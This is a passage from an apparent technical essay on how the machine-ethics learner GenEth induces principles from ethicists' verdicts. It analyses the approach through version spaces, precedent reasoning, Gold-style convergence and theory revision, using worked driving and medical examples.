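This can happen with ethical cases too. Suppose there are twenty duties and ten judged cases, and each case has its own pair of duties on which the approved action is 1 better, with the other eighteen equal. To exclude each negative case, a clause needs a bound of 0 on either duty in that case's pair. Choosing one duty from each pair gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, most general clauses, each a different theory of which ten duties matter. The single most specific clause has a bound of 0 on all twenty. The driving domain has only five duties,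 which leaves little room for so many alternatives.

Haussler points out that if a single clause is enough, a program can find one without using G. It computes the most specific clause from the positive cases and then checks it against the negative ones. But this method fails for rules about relations between several objects, where both boundaries can grow exponentially. Even with two objects and simple yes-or-no attributes, deciding whether any single clause fits the examples is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A principle about what one person owes another, such as a guardian's duty to a patient, would belong to this harder class.

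Later work looked for other ways to store the space. *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces* introduced a representation that avoids the exponential growth for single-clause rules over attributes whose values form a hierarchy. *Version spaces and the consistency problem* (Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt, 2004) notes that both boundaries grow exponentially for many simple kinds of rule. *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets* (Hirsh et al., 1997) had shown that a program can do without boundaries if it can test whether any rule fits a given set of examples. To classify a new pair, the program runs the test twice on the judged cases, once with the pair added as a positive example and once with it added as a negative example. If each test finds a rule that fits, the rules that fit the judged cases disagree about the pair.

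### Rules with any number of clauses

This test is very easy for GenEth's kind of principle if the number of clauses is unlimited. The most specific rule then has one clause for each approved case, and that case's differentials are the clause's bounds. The most general rule covers every pair except those for which a single negative case scores at least as high on every duty.

All the surviving rules therefore agree that one action is preferable to another exactly when its differentials are at least as high, on every duty, as those of some approved case. They agree that it is not preferable exactly when this condition holds with the two actions swapped. They disagree about every other pair. A program can run this test by comparing the new pair with each stored case, without learning a principle.

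The version space is empty exactly when two approved cases have differentials that sum to zero or less on every duty. The two can be the same case, if the approved action does no better than its rival on any duty. GenEth's loop fails under the same condition, because the negative of one case is then at least as strong as the positive of the other. The six driving cases give 21 sums, including each case added to itself, and every sum is positive on at least one duty.

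Suppose the ethicists later consider a driver who drifts out of lane as in Case 2 but is also slightly over the speed limit, and they say to leave the driver alone. The approved differentials are (0, −2, 2, −1, 0). Adding them to those of Case 2 gives (0, 0, 0, −1, 0), so no principle of any length fits both verdicts. The ethicists have said that the car should take over when the driver drifts, but not when the driver drifts and speeds. This is not one of the two contradictions that Anderson and Anderson describe GenEth detecting, because the approved action does better on autonomy and the two cases have different differentials. Checking the sums would detect it as soon as somebody entered the case.

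In the driving dilemma, taking control always has an autonomy differential of −2. The collision, speed and harm differentials can each take nine values and the lane differential five, which makes 3,645 possible cases, although some may never occur on a road. With six verdicts, the agreement test settles 760 of the 3,645, or about 21 per cent. Case 4 adds nothing to this total because Case 6 already implies its verdict. Taking control at the hay bale prevents more harm than taking control for the person in the road, does more to prevent a collision and reduces autonomy by the same amount.

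The same test gives a very different result for the medical program MedEthEx. Its four training cases settle 16 of the 18 possible cases, including all nine in which the patient's refusal is fully autonomous. In the two open cases, the refusal is less than fully autonomous and loses no benefit, but would cause some harm in one case and severe harm in the other. MedEthEx's principle had to go beyond what the four verdicts implied only in these two cases.

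### Why even this needs a bias

The agreement test works only because the language excludes most conceivable rules. Mitchell made the general point in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition of bias as any basis for preferring one generalisation to another "other than strict consistency with the instances".

If any set of pairs could be a rule, each surviving rule that covers a new pair would have a counterpart that differs only in not covering it. Exactly half of the surviving rules would therefore cover the new pair, however many other pairs the ethicists had judged. A thousand verdicts about drivers would not help predict the verdict on the next driver, unless that case had exactly the same numbers as an earlier one.

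Gordon and desJardins distinguish representational bias, which limits the rules a program can express, from procedural bias, which affects how it searches among them. GenEth has both, since it can express only lower bounds on duty differentials and it searches from general rules toward specific ones. Candidate elimination is also limited by the language in which its rules are expressed, but it doesn't favor any of the rules that fit the cases over the others.

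The bias in GenEth's language includes a moral assumption, because a rule made of lower bounds can never count an improvement on a duty against an action. If the car should take over when doing so prevents some harm, it should also take over when doing so prevents more harm and nothing else changes. That seems safe for driving, and it fits Ross's prima facie duties, which always count in favour of an action even when a stronger duty wins. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy and other particularists reject this assumption for ethics in general. They hold that a feature that supports one action can count against another. A bully's enjoyment, for example, seems to make bullying worse, although enjoyment usually counts as a benefit. To handle such a case, the ethicists would have to score the bully's enjoyment as something other than a benefit before giving the case to the learner.

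### Reasoning from precedent

Lawyers use an argument much like the agreement test when they say that a precedent applies a fortiori, meaning with even greater force. *A Factor-Based Definition of Precedential Constraint* (Horty and Bench-Capon, 2012) formalises this argument for cases described by factors that favour one side or the other. If a court has found for the plaintiff, a later court must do the same in any case that has all the same factors in the plaintiff's favour and no new ones in the defendant's. Replacing the factors with duty differentials gives the agreement test.

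Courts also give reasons, and Horty and Bench-Capon show how these let a precedent settle more cases. In Case 4, the differentials for taking control at the hay bale are 1 on collision, −2 on autonomy and 4 on harm. Consider a similar case in which taking control makes no difference to the collision. Case 4 alone doesn't settle this a fortiori, because the new case is weaker on one duty. But if the ethicists had said they approved taking control because it protects people, their reason would apply equally to the new case. GenEth records the features of each case and the verdict, but not which feature decided it. Asking ethicists which feature was decisive would make each verdict settle more cases, although ethicists who agree on a verdict may disagree about the reason.

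Canavotto and Horty (2022), in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning*, propose this approach for machine ethics, with a robot childminder as one of their examples. People decide cases as they come up, and each decision must be consistent with the earlier ones. If the earlier decisions leave a case open, whoever decides it can go either way, and that choice constrains later decisions. GenEth's principle, by contrast, usually gives an answer to an open case immediately, but the answer may change when the program next rebuilds the principle.

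In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning: From Theory to Data*, van Woerkom, Grossi, Prakken and Verheij (2024) apply this kind of reasoning to real data sets by treating each record as a precedent. They pay special attention to "landmark" cases, whose outcomes don't follow from any other case. All the driving cases except Case 4 are landmarks. An ethics board could check the basis of a principle by reading only the landmarks.

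Precedent gives no answer in most possible driving cases, which is a serious drawback when a car has only a second or two to act. It also doesn't produce a short statement of what the verdicts have in common, and such a statement was the most useful result of MedEthEx. These are reasons to learn a principle as well, but the program could still report whether a verdict followed from the judged cases or only from its choice among the rules that fit them.

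### The price of the general end

GenEth chooses rules near the general end of the version space, and general rules produce ties. After two cases, its principle was "lane ≥ 1; or lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1". Suppose the driver drifts only slightly, so that the differentials for taking control over leaving the driver alone are (0, 1, −2). These satisfy the first clause. Swapping the actions gives (0, −1, 2), which satisfies the second clause. Under this principle, each action is therefore preferable to the other.

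The Andersons treat actions that tie in this way as equally preferable. That is hard to defend here, because the ethicists haven't judged any case of slight drifting. The agreement test more accurately classifies the pair as open. The distinction matters because treating the actions as equally good would permit the car to do either, when the lack of a decision is a reason to ask, or at least to have a cautious default.

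The principle can even rank an action equal to one that is better on every duty where the two differ. Suppose the car has a third option, such as nudging the steering wheel, which reduces autonomy by less than taking control does. If the nudge is 1 worse than leaving the driver alone on both lane-keeping and autonomy, its differentials are (0, −1, −1). The second clause covers them, so the principle ranks the two actions equally, even though leaving the driver alone is better on both duties.

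The final principle, learned from all six cases, has a more extreme version of the same fault. Its long clause sets a bound of −1 on lane-keeping, autonomy, speed and harm, and no bound on collision. It therefore covers (−4, −1, −1, −1, −1), an action that is worse on all five duties and much worse on collision. The lane clause covers the pair with the actions swapped, so the result is again a tie.

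That example needs a third option, but a similar one arises in the original dilemma. Suppose the car is about to hit an empty parked van hard, nobody is in danger, and taking control would prevent the crash. The differentials are (4, 0, −2, 0, 0). The collision clause supports taking control and the long clause supports leaving the driver alone, so the car has no reason to prevent the crash. Over the 3,645 possible cases, the six-case principle gives these results:

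| Result | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One action wins, and the judged cases already imply it | 760 | 20.9% |
| One action wins, but the judged cases leave it open | 310 | 8.5% |
| The two actions tie | 2,575 | 70.6% |

So the principle ties in most possible cases, and goes beyond the agreement test in only 310. A truly most general rule would tie in every open case. The most specific rule would cover neither order of an open pair, so it would give no preference. Both rules pick the same winners in the settled cases and none in the open ones, but the general rule's ties appear to mean that the actions are equally good, while the specific rule appears to give no judgment.

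Ties also make the ranking of actions intransitive. For example, under the two-case principle, three actions might differ only in lane-keeping, with values of −1, 0 and 1. The middle action ties with both of the others because the second clause allows a loss of 1, but the best action beats the worst because the clause doesn't allow a loss of 2. The Andersons' plan to sort actions into groups of equal preference can't work here, since the middle action would have to be in the same group as both of the others.

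Outright wins don't cause this problem. Under the six-case principle, one action beats another outright when it meets three conditions:

- It is no worse on collision, lane-keeping or harm.
- It is no worse on speed, unless it is at least 2 better on harm.
- It is at least 2 better on lane-keeping, autonomy, speed or harm.

If A beats B and B beats C in this sense, the two advantages add up to another of the same kind, so A beats C. A robot could therefore discard every action that another one beats, and it would always have at least one left. It would still need another way to choose among the remaining actions.

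GenEth's six-case principle could be more general. The speed bound in its long clause could drop from −1 to −3 without covering a negative case, though none of the other eight bounds can go any lower.

Besides the lower speed bound, the most general rule in the whole language has two clauses that GenEth lacks: "speed ≥ 3", and "speed ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −1". The first, which FORTE might have added to its repaired principle, makes no exception for harm. GenEth's speeding clause does make that exception, and the most general rule contains both clauses because no judged case rules out either. Maximum generality is therefore a doubtful aim for an ethical principle, since it admits every reason that the ethicists haven't yet rejected, including reasons that nobody has proposed.

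VanLehn and Ball limit such collections by requiring rules to be "reduced", an idea they developed while studying how students learn arithmetic procedures. A rule is reduced if deleting any of its clauses would make it disagree with the examples. Each clause must therefore cover some positive case that no other clause covers, so a rule can't have more clauses than there are positive cases. VanLehn and Ball say that every comparable learning program they know of meets this requirement. GenEth's six-case principle doesn't meet it, because its collision clause is redundant.

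Deleting the collision clause would stop the principle from supporting a swerve towards a pedestrian to save a parked van. But it would also change the verdict on the severe crash in which nobody is in danger, from a tie to leaving the driver alone and letting the crash happen. The ethicists haven't judged a case that sets damage to vehicles against autonomy alone, so the answer depends on the rule used to choose which clauses to keep.

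### Choosing the next case

GenEth's help system suggests what type of case might refine the principle further. The agreement test allows a more exact comparison, because it shows how many open cases each possible answer would settle. Here are three questions for the ethicists, each about a driver who isn't endangering anyone:

| Should the car take control to… | Newly settled if yes | Newly settled if no |
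|---|---|---|
| prevent a slight collision? (1, 0, −2, 0, 0) | 64 | 75 |
| prevent a severe collision? (4, 0, −2, 0, 0) | 16 | 300 |
| stop mild speeding? (0, 0, −2, 2, 0) | 40 | 60 |

The third question resembles the one about mild speeding in the Ethical Turing Test. GenEth's principle determines an answer to it, but the six verdicts are consistent with more than one.

The question about a severe collision could settle the most cases, but only if the ethicists give the less likely answer. Most would presumably say yes, which would settle just 16 more cases. The question about a slight collision would settle at least 64 either way, and a yes would also imply a yes for the severe collision. Every possible case counts equally in these totals, though some matter more than others. A car company might reasonably ask about the severe collision first, because a tie there could do the most damage.

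## Whether the revisions ever settle on the right rule

Ethicists could answer such questions for years while the program kept changing its principle. In 1967 E. Mark Gold, a computer scientist interested in how children learn to speak, defined success for such a process. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes his model, in which the learner receives an endless series of examples and outputs a rule after each one. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always outputs the same correct rule. Gold called this identification in the limit. The learner may be wrong any finite number of times before that point, and it has no deadline for reaching it.

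The definition only makes sense for a class of possible rules. Johnson (2004) points out in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* that any single rule is trivially learnable, because a program that always outputs that rule "learns" it perfectly. The interesting question is whether one program would find the right rule whichever member of the class it was.

For ethical principles, "correct" has to mean that the rule agrees with every verdict the ethicists would give. If they are all wrong about the hospital run, a learner that meets Gold's standard will eventually adopt their mistaken verdict and keep it.

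### Crossing rules off a list

The simplest learner that meets Gold's standard works through a list of all the rules in the language. After each case, it outputs the first rule that fits every case so far. If the first correct rule is number 500, each of the 499 rules before it is wrong about some case that the learner will eventually see. The learner then drops that rule and never returns to it, because it remembers every case. It reaches rule 500 after at most 499 changes and stays there, because no true verdict can contradict a correct rule.

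A list of every possible rule is a hopeless thing to search in practice. Kawasaki and colleagues give a more economical procedure, due to Philip Laird, that builds the list as it goes. It starts with the rule that covers everything and keeps a queue of rules to try next:

1. If the current rule misses an approved case, discard it. Its more specific versions would miss the case too, so there is no point in trying them.
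2. If the rule covers every approved case but also covers a rejected one, add its refinements to the back of the queue.
3. Either way, take the next rule from the front.

For the first driving case, the starting clause sets lower bounds of (−2, −2, −2) on collision, lane-keeping and autonomy. It covers the negative case (0, 0, −2), so the program queues three clauses, each with one bound raised to −1. The clauses with a higher bound on collision or lane-keeping still cover the negative case, so their refinements join the queue. The third clause, "autonomy ≥ −1", fits, and GenEth learned the same clause. Case 2, which involves a drifting driver, then contradicts it. If the program may use only one clause, it tries the remaining candidates until the queue is empty, because no single clause fits both cases.

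If the language contains a correct rule, the program can't skip it. Every rule on the path from the starting rule to the correct one is at least as general as the correct one, so it covers every approved case, and the program always queues its refinements when discarding it. Each rule has only finitely many refinements, so only finitely many rules can come before the correct one in the queue. Each wrong rule among them is eventually removed by a case it gets wrong.

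Kawasaki and colleagues also prove a version of the convergence result for a program that starts from a roughly correct theory. The program queues more general theories when it misses an approved case and more specific ones when it covers a rejected case. The proof requires a specialising operator that can reach every theory more specific than a given one, and a generalising operator that can get from any theory back to the one that covers everything. A bad starting theory therefore can't prevent convergence, because the program can always abandon it. Kawasaki and colleagues leave open how to choose a good starting theory.

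### What Shapiro's theorem requires

Shapiro claims that his Model Inference System achieves identification in the limit over "a family of complexity classes of models". The restriction to complexity classes in effect bounds how much computation a proof may take. Without some bound, the program could run forever without determining whether its theory implies a fact. GenEth avoids this problem because it only compares a few numbers.

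Apart from that restriction, the result depends on four conditions:

- The language contains a correct theory.
- The cases eventually contradict every incorrect theory in the language.
- The oracle's answers are true.
- The refinement operator can reach a correct theory.

Van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng's counterexamples showed that Shapiro's own operator can fail the last condition. Ishizaka's *Model Inference Incorporating Generalization* (1987) gives a two-clause program for reversing a list that Shapiro's system can't learn. The program reverses everything after the first item and then appends a list containing just that item. Shapiro's operator can't build "a list containing just X" inside a condition, so it can't generate the clause, however many examples the system receives. A stronger operator could generate it, but would make the system much slower. GenEth's simpler clauses avoid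 the problem.

The second condition usually requires rejected cases as well as approved ones. Suppose a hospital wants a program to learn how many relatives a doctor may inform, but has records only of approved disclosures. The possible rules are "at most one", "at most two" and so on, plus "any number". The program sees disclosures to one relative until it settles on "at most one", then disclosures to two until it settles on "at most two", and so on. If it keeps raising the limit forever, it never settles, although every case fits "any number". If it jumps to "any number", it will be wrong whenever the true limit was the one just reached. Johnson gives the general form of this argument, which is the core of Gold's best-known theorem and applies to every learner, whatever its memory or strategy. A single rejected disclosure to four relatives would rule out "any number" and every limit of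 four or more. GenEth generates rejected cases automatically by swapping the actions in each approved pair.

### No signal on arrival

A program can hold the correct rule for years without anyone being able to tell. Mukouchi (1994), in *Inductive Inference of Recursive Concepts*, explains that ordinary inductive inference never finishes, so in general nobody can decide at any given moment whether the guesses have converged. After any number of cases, there may be another rule that agrees with all of them and differs on the next. A principle that has survived 200 cases unchanged might be right, or the ethicists might not yet have thought of the case that refutes it. A promise of eventual correctness is therefore of little use by itself to a regulator who has to approve a car on a particular date.

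Mukouchi also studies finite identification, a stricter standard in which the learner makes one guess and cannot revise it. A version space can meet this standard when the language is small enough, since the program can wait until only one rule is left and then announce it. The program still has to assume that the language contained the right rule to begin with, and it cannot check this by counting the surviving rules.

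### How many verdicts it would take

If the duties and their ranges are fixed, there are finitely many rules, so the revisions converge when the other conditions hold. The following counts, calculated for this report, cover rules like GenEth's with any number of clauses.

Take three duties with differentials from −2 to 2. There are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible lists, and a rule is any set of them that is closed upwards: if it contains one list, it contains every list at least as strong on every duty. Counting these sets is the same problem as counting the ways to stack cubes in the corner of a 5 × 5 × 5 box with no gaps or overhangs. The mathematician Percy MacMahon found a formula for that, a product over all i, j and k from 1 to 5:

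∏ (i + j + k − 1) / (i + j + k − 2) = 267,227,532

In the worst case, a yes-or-no verdict eliminates at most half of the remaining rules. There are more than 2²⁷ (134,217,728) rules to start with, so 27 verdicts can't guarantee finding the right one, however the cases are chosen. At least 28 are needed, and 2²⁸ is only just large enough to cover all the rules.

That figure comes from treating the two orders of a pair as separate questions, but a verdict for one action is also a verdict against the other, so a correct rule can't cover both a list and its mirror image. If ethicists always prefer one action whenever the two differ on some duty, only 6,650 of the 267 million rules remain possible, and the minimum falls from 28 verdicts to 13. The minimum would be higher if they could also answer "neither". At most 36 verdicts are needed, because there are 62 pairs of mirror-image lists and the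 answer is already known for the 26 in which one action is at least as good on every duty.

Some rules are much easier to pin down than others. A strict order of priority, with collision first, then lane-keeping, then autonomy, takes just two well-chosen verdicts:

| Verdict | What it settles |
|---|---|
| (1, −2, −2) is preferable | Any gain on collision outweighs everything else |
| (0, 1, −2) is preferable | With collision equal, any gain on lane-keeping outweighs autonomy |

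When the first two duties are equal, autonomy decides, and no verdict is needed. A rule that weights the three duties equally and also settles ties needs at least nine verdicts, one for each mirror-image pair in which the differentials add up to zero. An ethicist who believes in strict priorities could therefore teach the program very quickly, while one who believes in balancing the duties, as Ross did, would take longer.

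The number grows fast with more duties. In the driving dilemma, where taking control always costs 2 on autonomy, there were 3,645 possible cases. The cases in which the other four differentials add up to zero, leaving out the one where all four are zero, form 147 pairs of opposites. For each pair, a rule can support taking control in one case, in the other, or in neither, independently of what it does elsewhere. That makes at least 3¹⁴⁷ rules, so no method can be guaranteed to identify the right one with fewer than 233 verdicts, and the Andersons used six. A principle can give the right answer in most ordinary situations long before that, but identification in the limit requires the right answer in every case.

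### Verdicts that never come, and verdicts that are false

Even in a finite domain, the program has to encounter the relevant cases. Years might pass before anyone asks the ethicists to judge a severe collision with an empty van. This is the easier part of the second condition to fix, since a program can generate the missing cases and ask the ethicists about them.

The Andersons exclude cases on which ethicists disagree, so the training cases can never separate two rules that differ only on disputed cases. A learner that keeps a rule until a case contradicts it will still settle on one of them, but its answers to the disputed cases will depend on the order in which it searches. If agreement among ethicists is the standard, those cases have no correct answer and the program ought to abstain. When a principle simply returns "preferable", users can't tell which of its answers depend on search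 order.

A false verdict does more damage than a missing one. Laird's procedure keeps every case, so if the ethicists wrongly reject one action, the program discards every rule that approves it, including the correct one, and later verdicts can't bring that rule back. In a small language the program may then run out of rules, which will lead someone to look for the mistake. A richer language is likely to contain another rule that fits the false verdict and all the true ones, and the program can settle on that rule without any sign of error. The program can recover only by searching again after the ethicists withdraw the verdict.

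### When the list of duties keeps growing

The finite count holds only if nobody adds a duty. GenEth lets ethicists add them, and the driving domain went from three duties to five. In machine learning, Paul Utgoff called such a change a shift of bias, because it changes which rules the program can express.

Each new duty with five possible differentials multiplies the number of lists by five, from 125 to 625 to 3,125. Each of these languages is finite, and the program would eventually settle on a rule in any one of them. But it can converge only if the additions stop, because otherwise there is no final language to settle in.

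The revisions will stop if some finite set of duties is enough and the program adds a duty only when the verdicts require it. Once the set is complete, no correct verdict can require another. But a wrongly scored case looks just like evidence of a missing duty. If nobody records the threat against a patient, for example, an ethicist may invent a duty to explain why her case deserves a different verdict. Frequent mistakes like this could keep the list growing indefinitely.

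*A Note on Model Inference* (1993) looks more encouraging. It extends Shapiro's system to create theoretical terms, which are concepts missing from its original vocabulary, and reports that the system can still identify a concept in the limit. Earlier methods of creating such terms had no such guarantee. With this extension, a program that needed a concept of valid consent could build it from existing records of signatures and threats. It couldn't do so if nobody had recorded the threats, and a new duty in GenEth usually brings in information that the old cases lack.

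### If there is no rule to find

Particularists deny the first of Shapiro's conditions. Dancy argues that no finite set of principles captures how a feature can count for one action and against another. If he is right, no correct theory exists in GenEth's language or in any other language that people could write down.

This can't be literally true in a domain with fixed numbers. A table giving a verdict for each of the 125 possible lists of duty scores would be a finite rule, although perhaps one with too little pattern for GenEth to express. Dancy would presumably reject the lists themselves. Two dilemmas may score the same on every duty and still deserve different verdicts because of something not on the list, and after ethicists add that consideration, there will be another such pair. On this view, ethicists would have to keep adding duties, and the principle would never settle.

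The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 with an argument about learning. People learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, often in agreement with each other. If right actions shared no pattern describable in non-moral terms, nobody could do this, because the examples would give no guidance about new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that there must be such a pattern. Examples also give no guidance about new cases to a program whose language allows every set of cases as a rule.

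I would put the crux elsewhere, at what sort of pattern the argument supports.

 

People might recognise a resemblance among right actions without anyone being able to state it in a few clauses, much as they recognise a grammatical sentence without being able to write the grammar. A particularist can accept a pattern like that, but GenEth requires one that can be written as lower bounds on a handful of duties. In Gold's framework, if people learn morality from examples, then some class of rules is learnable by people, but that class may not be the one GenEth's language can express. People who have learned from different examples also disagree about hard cases, which suggests that the examples fix the pattern less firmly than the argument requires.

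### Learners that can give up

An ordinary learner has no defined behaviour when the right rule is missing from its language. It may search forever, and an observer can't tell this from slow progress. Mukouchi and Arikawa (1993), in *Inductive Inference Machines That Can Refute Hypothesis Spaces*, study learners that must either settle on the correct rule if the language contains it, or announce after finitely many examples that it doesn't and stop.

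Whether a learner can refute a language depends on which rules the language contains. Mukouchi and Arikawa give the example of the class of sets made up of all the multiples of at most n prime numbers. With n = 2, a learner that sees 2, 3 and 5 approved can refute the class at once, because a set containing all three would need three primes. A learner can also refute any finite collection of rules, given both approved and rejected examples. But if the language contains every finite set of cases, no learner can refute it, because the rule "approve exactly the cases approved so far" always fits. Mukouchi and Arikawa's main result is that limiting the size of the theory restores refutability. They prove this for a kind of logic program over strings of characters, with at most n clauses and a restriction on the length of the strings.

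In the driving domain, no single clause can cover any two of Cases 1, 2, 4 and 5 without also covering the negative of Case 1, because its lower bounds could be no higher than that negative's values, (0, 0, −2, 0, 0). Each of the four cases therefore needs its own clause. If an ethics board had limited the principle to three clauses so that drivers could remember it, a refuting learner would have stopped at Case 5, the reckless speeder, whereas GenEth adds another clause.

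An ethicist would learn from the announcement that no principle of the permitted form agrees with all the verdicts, and that adding cases can't change this. Like an empty version space, the announcement wouldn't show the cause. The board couldn't conclude that particularism is right, because the learner has ruled out only one language, and a larger one may still contain the right rule.

Mukouchi and Arikawa compare this with an older standard, reliable inference, under which a learner never settles on a wrong rule but needn't report failure and just keeps revising its rule. Mukouchi's thesis considers a third possibility, where the learner settles on a minimal approximation, a rule in the language that covers everything it should and as little else as possible. This might be a sensible compromise for document retrieval, but it is risky for ethics because any extra cases the rule covers would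 be actions that the ethicists reject.

### What a good starting theory saves

Identification in the limit sets no deadline, so a separate kind of analysis has to show how many cases a learner needs. In 1995 Mooney published one for theory revision. Esposito, Semeraro and colleagues (2000), in *Multistrategy Theory Revision*, credit him with formalising how close an initial theory is to the correct one. He measured the distance by the number of small edits that separate them, and asked how many random examples would be enough to make a large error unlikely. For theories without variables, the number grows in proportion to

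(d ln(s + d + n) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here d is the distance, s the size of the starting theory, n the number of observable features, ε the error rate that users will tolerate, and δ the chance of exceeding it. The distance matters most because the size of the theory and the number of features appear only inside a logarithm, so a large theory with one mistake needs few examples.

The reason is that only a limited number of theories lie within d edits of the starting one. A standard result for finite sets of rules shows the effect. If a learner picks any rule that fits its examples from a set of N candidates, then (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε random examples are enough. Take a principle with three clauses over three duties, which has nine bounds with five possible values each, and ask for at most 10 per cent error with 95 per cent confidence:

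| What the learner knows at the start | Candidates | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the form of the principle | 1,953,125 | 175 |
| At most two bounds are wrong | 613 | 95 |
| At most one bound is wrong | 37 | 67 |

Even the last figure is far above the number of judged cases in any of the Andersons' domains, and with six random cases the formula gives no guarantee. But the formula applies to examples drawn at random, and ethicists choose theirs. Verdicts on two chosen cases can identify a strict order of priority, while a random sample might need many cases to include both.

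Starting from an existing theory also helps only if that theory is close to the correct one. If the right rule is far from "never take control", a program that searches only near that starting rule would need fewer examples, but all its candidates would be wrong. Similarly, in FORTE's experiments with family relationships, learning without a starting theory did better than revising one with eight errors.

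### Whether the order of cases matters

Lange and colleagues note that Gold's model makes no assumption about the order of the examples. A learner that meets his standard must reach a correct rule whatever order the cases arrive in. But ethicists will stop after a finite number of cases, and the order can still affect which rule the program has at that point.

Some methods reach the same result whatever the order of the cases. A version space contains every rule that fits the cases, so their order doesn't change the final set, although it can affect how large the boundaries grow during learning. The learner that works through a fixed list always returns the first rule that fits, so order doesn't affect its result either. Learning theorists call a learner set-driven if it must give the same answer whenever it has seen the same examples, in any order. *U-shaped, iterative, and iterative-with-counter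 learning* treats this as one of several well-studied restrictions.

The order of cases can also affect what Shapiro's system learns, because it corrects one clause at a time and keeps each clause until something refutes it. A clause added to explain an early case can remain after later clauses make it unnecessary. FORTE considers all its cases together, so their order doesn't matter within a single run. If it is rerun after each new case, though, the result can depend on the order in which the cases arrived. For example, if the reckless speeder comes before the hospital run, FORTE might learn "speed ≥ 1" and then add a condition about harm when the hospital run contradicts that rule. If the hospital run comes first, FORTE can start with "speed ≥ 3" and have no reason to add the condition about harm.

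Ishizaka describes a more serious failure in his system, GEMINI, which generalises approved examples by keeping what they have in common. He gave it examples of joining two lists in two runs. In the first, GEMINI received a rejected example third, when its rule still required the first list to begin with a particular item, and it went on to find a correct clause. In the second, it received an approved example with an empty first list before the rejected one. It then dropped the requirement that the first list contain anything, and no added condition could repair the clause. His remedy is to detect when a generalisation has gone too far, divide the approved examples into groups, and generalise each group separately.

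GenEth starts again from all its stored cases, so an earlier principle can't distort the new one in this way. The order of the cases still affects the principles it produces before the last case arrives, such as "never take control" from Case 1 alone, and it may also influence which duties the ethicists think to add. But GenEth rebuilds even when the old principle was right about the new case, so it can replace a correct principle with another that fits the cases so far but fails on a later one. It could avoid this by changing its principle only when a new case contradicts it, since a learner that does so never gives up a correct rule, provided the verdicts are true. Learning theorists call it a U-shape when a learner abandons a correct rule and later returns to it. *U-shaped, iterative, and iterative-with-counter learning* proves that learners with limited memory can learn any class of languages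 without U-shapes if they can learn it at all.

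## Whether the rule changes no more than it must

A learner that keeps its principle until a case contradicts it must then decide how much to change the principle. Researchers in theory revision usually favor the smallest possible change. Richards and Mooney want a revised theory to be "as semantically and syntactically similar" to the old one as it can be, so both its verdicts and its text should stay similar. But a small change to the text can be a large change to the verdicts, and vice versa. Logicians who study belief revision use a third standard, the number of old conclusions a theory gives up.

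### Counting edits and counting verdicts

Wogulis measures the distance between the texts of two theories as the smallest number of conditions one would have to add, delete or replace to turn one theory into the other. Several new clauses can be based on the same old clause. Deleting a whole clause counts as one edit for each of its conditions and one for its conclusion.

If each bound counts as one condition, the hand-made repair of GenEth's four-case driving principle takes four edits. Two change the autonomy clause by tightening its harm bound and adding a speed bound. The other two each copy the clause "lane ≥ 1" and replace its condition, which gives "harm ≥ 1" and "speed ≥ 3".

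No principle made of lower bounds can fit all six cases with fewer edits. Any clause that covers Case 1 must exclude the reckless speeder and the person in the road, which takes at least two edits to any of the old clauses. Case 5 needs a clause with a positive bound on speed, and Case 6 needs a separate clause with a positive bound on harm, but the old principle has neither. GenEth's six-case principle is five edits from the old one because its speeding clause has a second condition, "harm ≥ −1".

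The number of edits to a rule is a poor measure of how much its meaning changes. Wogulis gives a rule that a number is a positive even number if it is greater than 0 and even. Replacing "greater" with "less" takes one edit but makes the rule wrong about every positive even number. Esposito and colleagues point out that, conversely, theories with the same consequences can differ in compactness and readability.

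The second measure counts the cases in which the verdict changes. The driving dilemma has 3,645 possible cases, and in each a principle can favour taking control, favour leaving the driver alone, rank the two equally, or give no preference. The hand-made repair changes the verdict in 1,082 cases and GenEth's principle changes it in 1,096. Most of the repair's changes (665) turn a verdict for leaving the driver alone into a tie.

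Far fewer changes would have been enough. Any principle made of lower bounds that accepts the verdicts in Cases 5 and 6 must also favour taking control in every case where the reasons for it are at least as strong. The old principle gets 125 of those cases wrong, so 125 results have to change. A seven-clause principle changes exactly those and no others:

| Principle for all six cases | Clauses | Edits to the four-case principle | Results changed, out of 3,645 |
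|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made repair | 5 | 4 | 1,082 |
| GenEth's principle | 5 | 5 | 1,096 |
| Fewest changed results | 7 | 12 | 125 |

The seven-clause principle achieves this by copying the two new cases into clauses almost as they stand. For example, one clause favours taking control if doing so is at least 4 better on speed and no worse on collision, lane-keeping or harm. The principle treats a slightly less reckless speeder exactly as before, so the revision hardly generalises beyond Case 5. Richards and Mooney make the same complaint about belief revision. They say it tends to memorise exceptions, whereas a learner should find a condition that applies to new cases.

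### Taking back one conclusion

Garcia, Lefèvre and colleagues (2019) list three principles of belief revision: accept the new information, keep the beliefs consistent, and change the initial beliefs as little as possible. The standard framework, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It treats a theory as the set of everything that follows from it, and sets postulates for removing one conclusion. The conclusion must be removed, nothing new may be added, and a theory that never contained the conclusion must stay the same. The most demanding postulate, recovery, requires that adding the conclusion back restore everything the theory used to imply.

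Wrobel, in *On the proper definition of minimality in specialization and theory revision*, asks what these postulates mean for a learning program. His answer is easiest to follow with a theory of three statements:

- Ann signed the form.
- Anyone who signed consented.
- Disclosure is permitted for anyone who consented.

The ethicists say that Ann did not consent. Stephen Muggleton and Michael Bain had proposed that a program should then keep as many of the theory's consequences as it can without implying that she did. Wrobel shows that this approach works badly, although it seems the natural meaning of minimal change.

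A program that keeps as many of the old theory's consequences as possible can keep conclusions that have lost their support. The old theory implied that Ann's records may be disclosed, and the only reason was that she had consented. If the program drops the claim that she consented, it may still keep the conclusion that disclosure is permitted, because that conclusion doesn't imply that she consented. The set of consequences is also infinite, and there is no general way to determine whether a finite list of rules would produce the ones that remain.

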